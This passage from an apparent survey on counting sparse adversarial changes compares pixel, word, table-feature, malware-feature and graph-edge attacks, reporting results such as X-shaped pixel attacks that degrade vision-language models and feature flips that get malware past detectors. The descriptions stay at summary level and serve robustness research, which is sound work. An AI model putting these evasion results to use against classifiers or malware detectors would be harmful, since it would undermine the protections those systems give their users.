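Vision-language models relate images to text, so they can label a photograph, describe it or answer questions about it. Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked such models in *XSPA* by changing only the pixels on two diagonal lines that form an X. The X covers 1,532 pixels, or 1.04%, of a 384-by-384 image. They optimised the changes on CLIP-style models, which match images with text labels, and then gave the altered images to other models.

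On 300 photographs, the share of correct labels fell from 97% to 30% on the most affected CLIP-style model and from 98% to 64% on the least affected. GPT-4 rated how well captions matched the photographs, and the average rating fell from 70.2 to 11.6 for OpenFlamingo, but only from 75.0 to 59.0 for one version of BLIP-2. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 63% to 19% for another version of BLIP-2 and from 64% to 49% for LLaVA-1.6.

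These effects depend heavily on how failure is defined. Hu and colleagues also tested whether one altered image could produce the same wrong category across several tasks. Altering 1,532 pixels per image made the CLIP model choose the attacker's category for 177 of 214 suitable images. None of the captions mentioned that category, and only nine images produced even one of the intended wrong answers.

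Grading adds further uncertainty. In a smaller check, GPT-4 scored captions about 3.3 points higher than GPT-4o-mini did on a scale of 0 to 30.

A fixed pattern such as the X cannot estimate a minimum count, because the minimum depends on every possible set of positions. If the X fools a model, the minimum is at most 1,532 pixels, but a handful of others might have been enough. If the X fails, other sets of pixels may still succeed.

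Hu and colleagues' control shows how much the pixels' positions matter. They attacked the CLIP-style model ViT-B/16 with the same number of pixels, but chose those with the largest loss gradients. This attack produced the chosen label on 94.4% of images, compared with 83.4% for the X. So on at least 11% of the images, the X failed but 1,532 pixels chosen by gradient were enough.

### Patches and scattered pixels on vision transformers

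For a vision transformer, one could count changed patches instead of changed pixels. A 384-by-384 image contains 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An attacker who changes 1,532 pixels could almost fill six patches or change two or three pixels in every patch, so the same pixel count can correspond to 6 changed patches or 576.

*Patch-Fool* hypothesizes that transformers resist a few pixel changes per patch better than changes to a whole patch. Limiting only the total number of changed pixels can't properly test this, because the attacker can still fill a patch. A fairer test would also limit the changes per patch, for instance to three, and compare the result with whole-patch attacks that change the same total number of pixels.

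Hu and colleagues' experiments on ViT-B/16 are a partial substitute. Among seven shapes with 1,532 pixels each, the X caused the most errors, and pixels chosen by gradient caused even more. Neither comparison controls for the number of patches changed, so the hypothesis remains open.

### Words, and what they mean

The number of edits is the natural measure for text, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a pixel. A common version is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses it for certificates of robustness. Comparing two texts position by position would work badly, because one word inserted at the start shifts all the others. Here too, the count depends on the unit, since one word can consist of several tokens (the pieces in which a language model reads text) and many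 characters.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Adding "not" to "the film is good" takes one edit and reverses its meaning. A test that keeps the old label would count a correct answer as an error, as with the hand-edited digits in the first section.

An attack that replaces very few words can still change what a text means. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on classifiers that detect propaganda, rumours and other misinformation. At least 2,130 of the 6,503 successful attacks replaced a single word. People who judged a sample of the altered texts found that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. One swap produced the sentence "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants." The sample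 came from a fact-checking dataset, and nearly all of it targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa model. The attacks on that model and dataset had scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity.

The same experiments had mixed results on whether adversarial training makes an attacker edit more. On news articles, the altered texts had a character similarity to the originals of 0.99 for BiLSTM (an older type of network), 0.97 for BERT and 0.91 for the adversarially trained RoBERTa, so the attack changed RoBERTa's texts most. On the fact-checking data, the order was reversed, at 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97 respectively. RoBERTa also differs from the other two models in more than its training, and the researchers tuned the attack separately for each model and task.

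Text length affects counts in the same way as image size does. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, attacked BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, replacing words only with synonyms. The table compares their attack with an older one, HLA, at the smallest query budgets. Both attacks succeeded on the same share of texts. The word counts are rough because they are the average share of words replaced multiplied by the average text length.

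| Attack | Short reviews (20 words on average) | Long reviews (215 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| HLA | 31.0%, about 6 words | 22.9%, about 49 words |
| LBA | 14.0%, about 3 words | 4.2%, about 9 words |

BERT looks more robust on long reviews when we count the words changed, but more fragile when we measure them as a share of the text. The choice of attack matters even more, with a fivefold difference between attacks on the long reviews.

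Limiting the attack to synonyms preserves meaning better, but not fully. In a separate test, ten volunteers assigned the original sentiment to 90.6% of the long reviews altered by LBA, but only 70.4% of the short ones. Changing three words out of 20 leaves little context for recovering the meaning.

Some inputs contain several kinds of unit. For scanned documents, *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets separate limits on how far text boxes may move, what share of the characters may change and how much the pixels may change. Combining these changes into one number would require deciding how much pixel change is equivalent to moving a text box.

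### Columns in a table

A table row can mix numbers, such as a person's age, with categories, such as marital status. A category usually enters a model as a group of yes-or-no features, one per option. Changing "married" to "single" then alters two features but only one column.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on four types of model and eleven datasets. One dataset, Adult, has 105 features after this conversion, of which 99 encode categories and six are numbers. Most of the attacks on neural networks changed 72% to 99% of the numerical features but at most 1% of the categorical ones. An attack that changes all six numbers in a person's record alters only 5.7% of the features.

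Projected gradient descent, by contrast, changed about half of the 99 categorical features. These features encode eight columns, so a valid new row can differ from the original in at most 16 of them. A row with about 50 changed features therefore does not describe a possible person.

None of the five attacks minimises the number of changed features, and the benchmark contains no adversarially trained models. Its figures measure how the attacks spread their changes more than how robust the models are.

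### Malware features

Android malware detectors often represent an app as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. Each changed feature changes by exactly 1, so the l0 count equals the l1 norm and the squared l2 norm, and the l-infinity norm is 1 however many features change. Comparing sparse and dense attacks is therefore much less difficult than it is for images.

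The clearest comparison of standard and robust models outside images comes from malware detection. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, adapted σ-zero to binary features and attacked detectors that take 10,000 such features as input. They tested the attack on 3,104 malicious apps, and the table shows how often it made them look harmless. The median covers only successful attacks.

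| Detector | Success with up to 10 changes | Success with up to 50 changes | Success with no limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM, adversarial training | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
| PAD-SMA, adversarial training plus a detector of attacks | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |
| AT-MaxMA, adversarial training on several attacks | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |

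Adversarial training raised the median from 4 to between 10 and 30, a larger relative gain than l-infinity training gives on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the attacks in training and testing flip the same kind of feature by the same amount, whereas the l-infinity attacks used to train image models never turn a black pixel white.

As with images, weak attacks had made the defences look better than they were. In earlier tests with 15 gradient-based attacks, the success rate against PAD-SMA was below 17%, even with no limit on the number of changes.

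Part of the gain may come from AT-MaxMA flagging apps more readily. It wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless apps, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary detector. A detector that flagged every app would have no minimum count, because no change could make it miss a malicious app.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that guards against this by requiring a false-alarm rate of at most 1% before it measures detection at 25, 50 and 100 changed features. Any one app has only a tiny fraction of the 1,461,078 possible features, so it means little that 100 changes are about 0.007% of the total.

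Linear detectors show the effect of spreading out the weights, as models A and B did in the first section. Drebin is an ordinary linear detector, and SecSVM is a hardened version that caps each feature's weight. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that its attack always succeeded, changing an average of 1.0 features on Drebin and 6.2 on SecSVM. An older, weaker attack needed 20.7 on Drebin and 26.6 on SecSVM. SecSVM therefore looks about six times as robust as Drebin under the stronger attack, but only 1.3 times as robust under the weaker one.

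### Edges in a graph

In a graph, such as a network of papers that cite one another, the count is usually the number of edges the attacker adds or removes. It can be given as a percentage of the existing edges or of all possible edges. A graph with 3,000 nodes and 8,000 edges has about 4.5 million possible edges, so 400 changes are 5% of the existing edges and 0.009% of the possible ones.

A total budget is usually not enough, because an attacker could use all of it on one node. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) therefore adds a limit for each node and specifies which edges may change. Under such rules, *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) defines a node's robustness radius as the largest total budget with which an attacker cannot change the node's predicted class. This is the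 graph version of the maximum safe radius for images.

Many attacks target a whole set of nodes at once, so an attack can again succeed on some and fail on others. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, set the budget as a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes and measured accuracy over all of those nodes. An attacker with 250 edge changes for 500 nodes has half a change per node, though one change can affect several predictions. Accuracy at that budget does not show how many edge changes it takes to change the class of a typical node.

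An evolutionary search for attacks on graphs lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best previous attack, so earlier tests had overestimated robustness on graphs too. The study also avoids a common set-up in which the model trains on the same graph that the attacker later alters. In that set-up, a model could become perfectly robust by memorising the original edges and ignoring any change, so a high count would not show how it handles a new graph.
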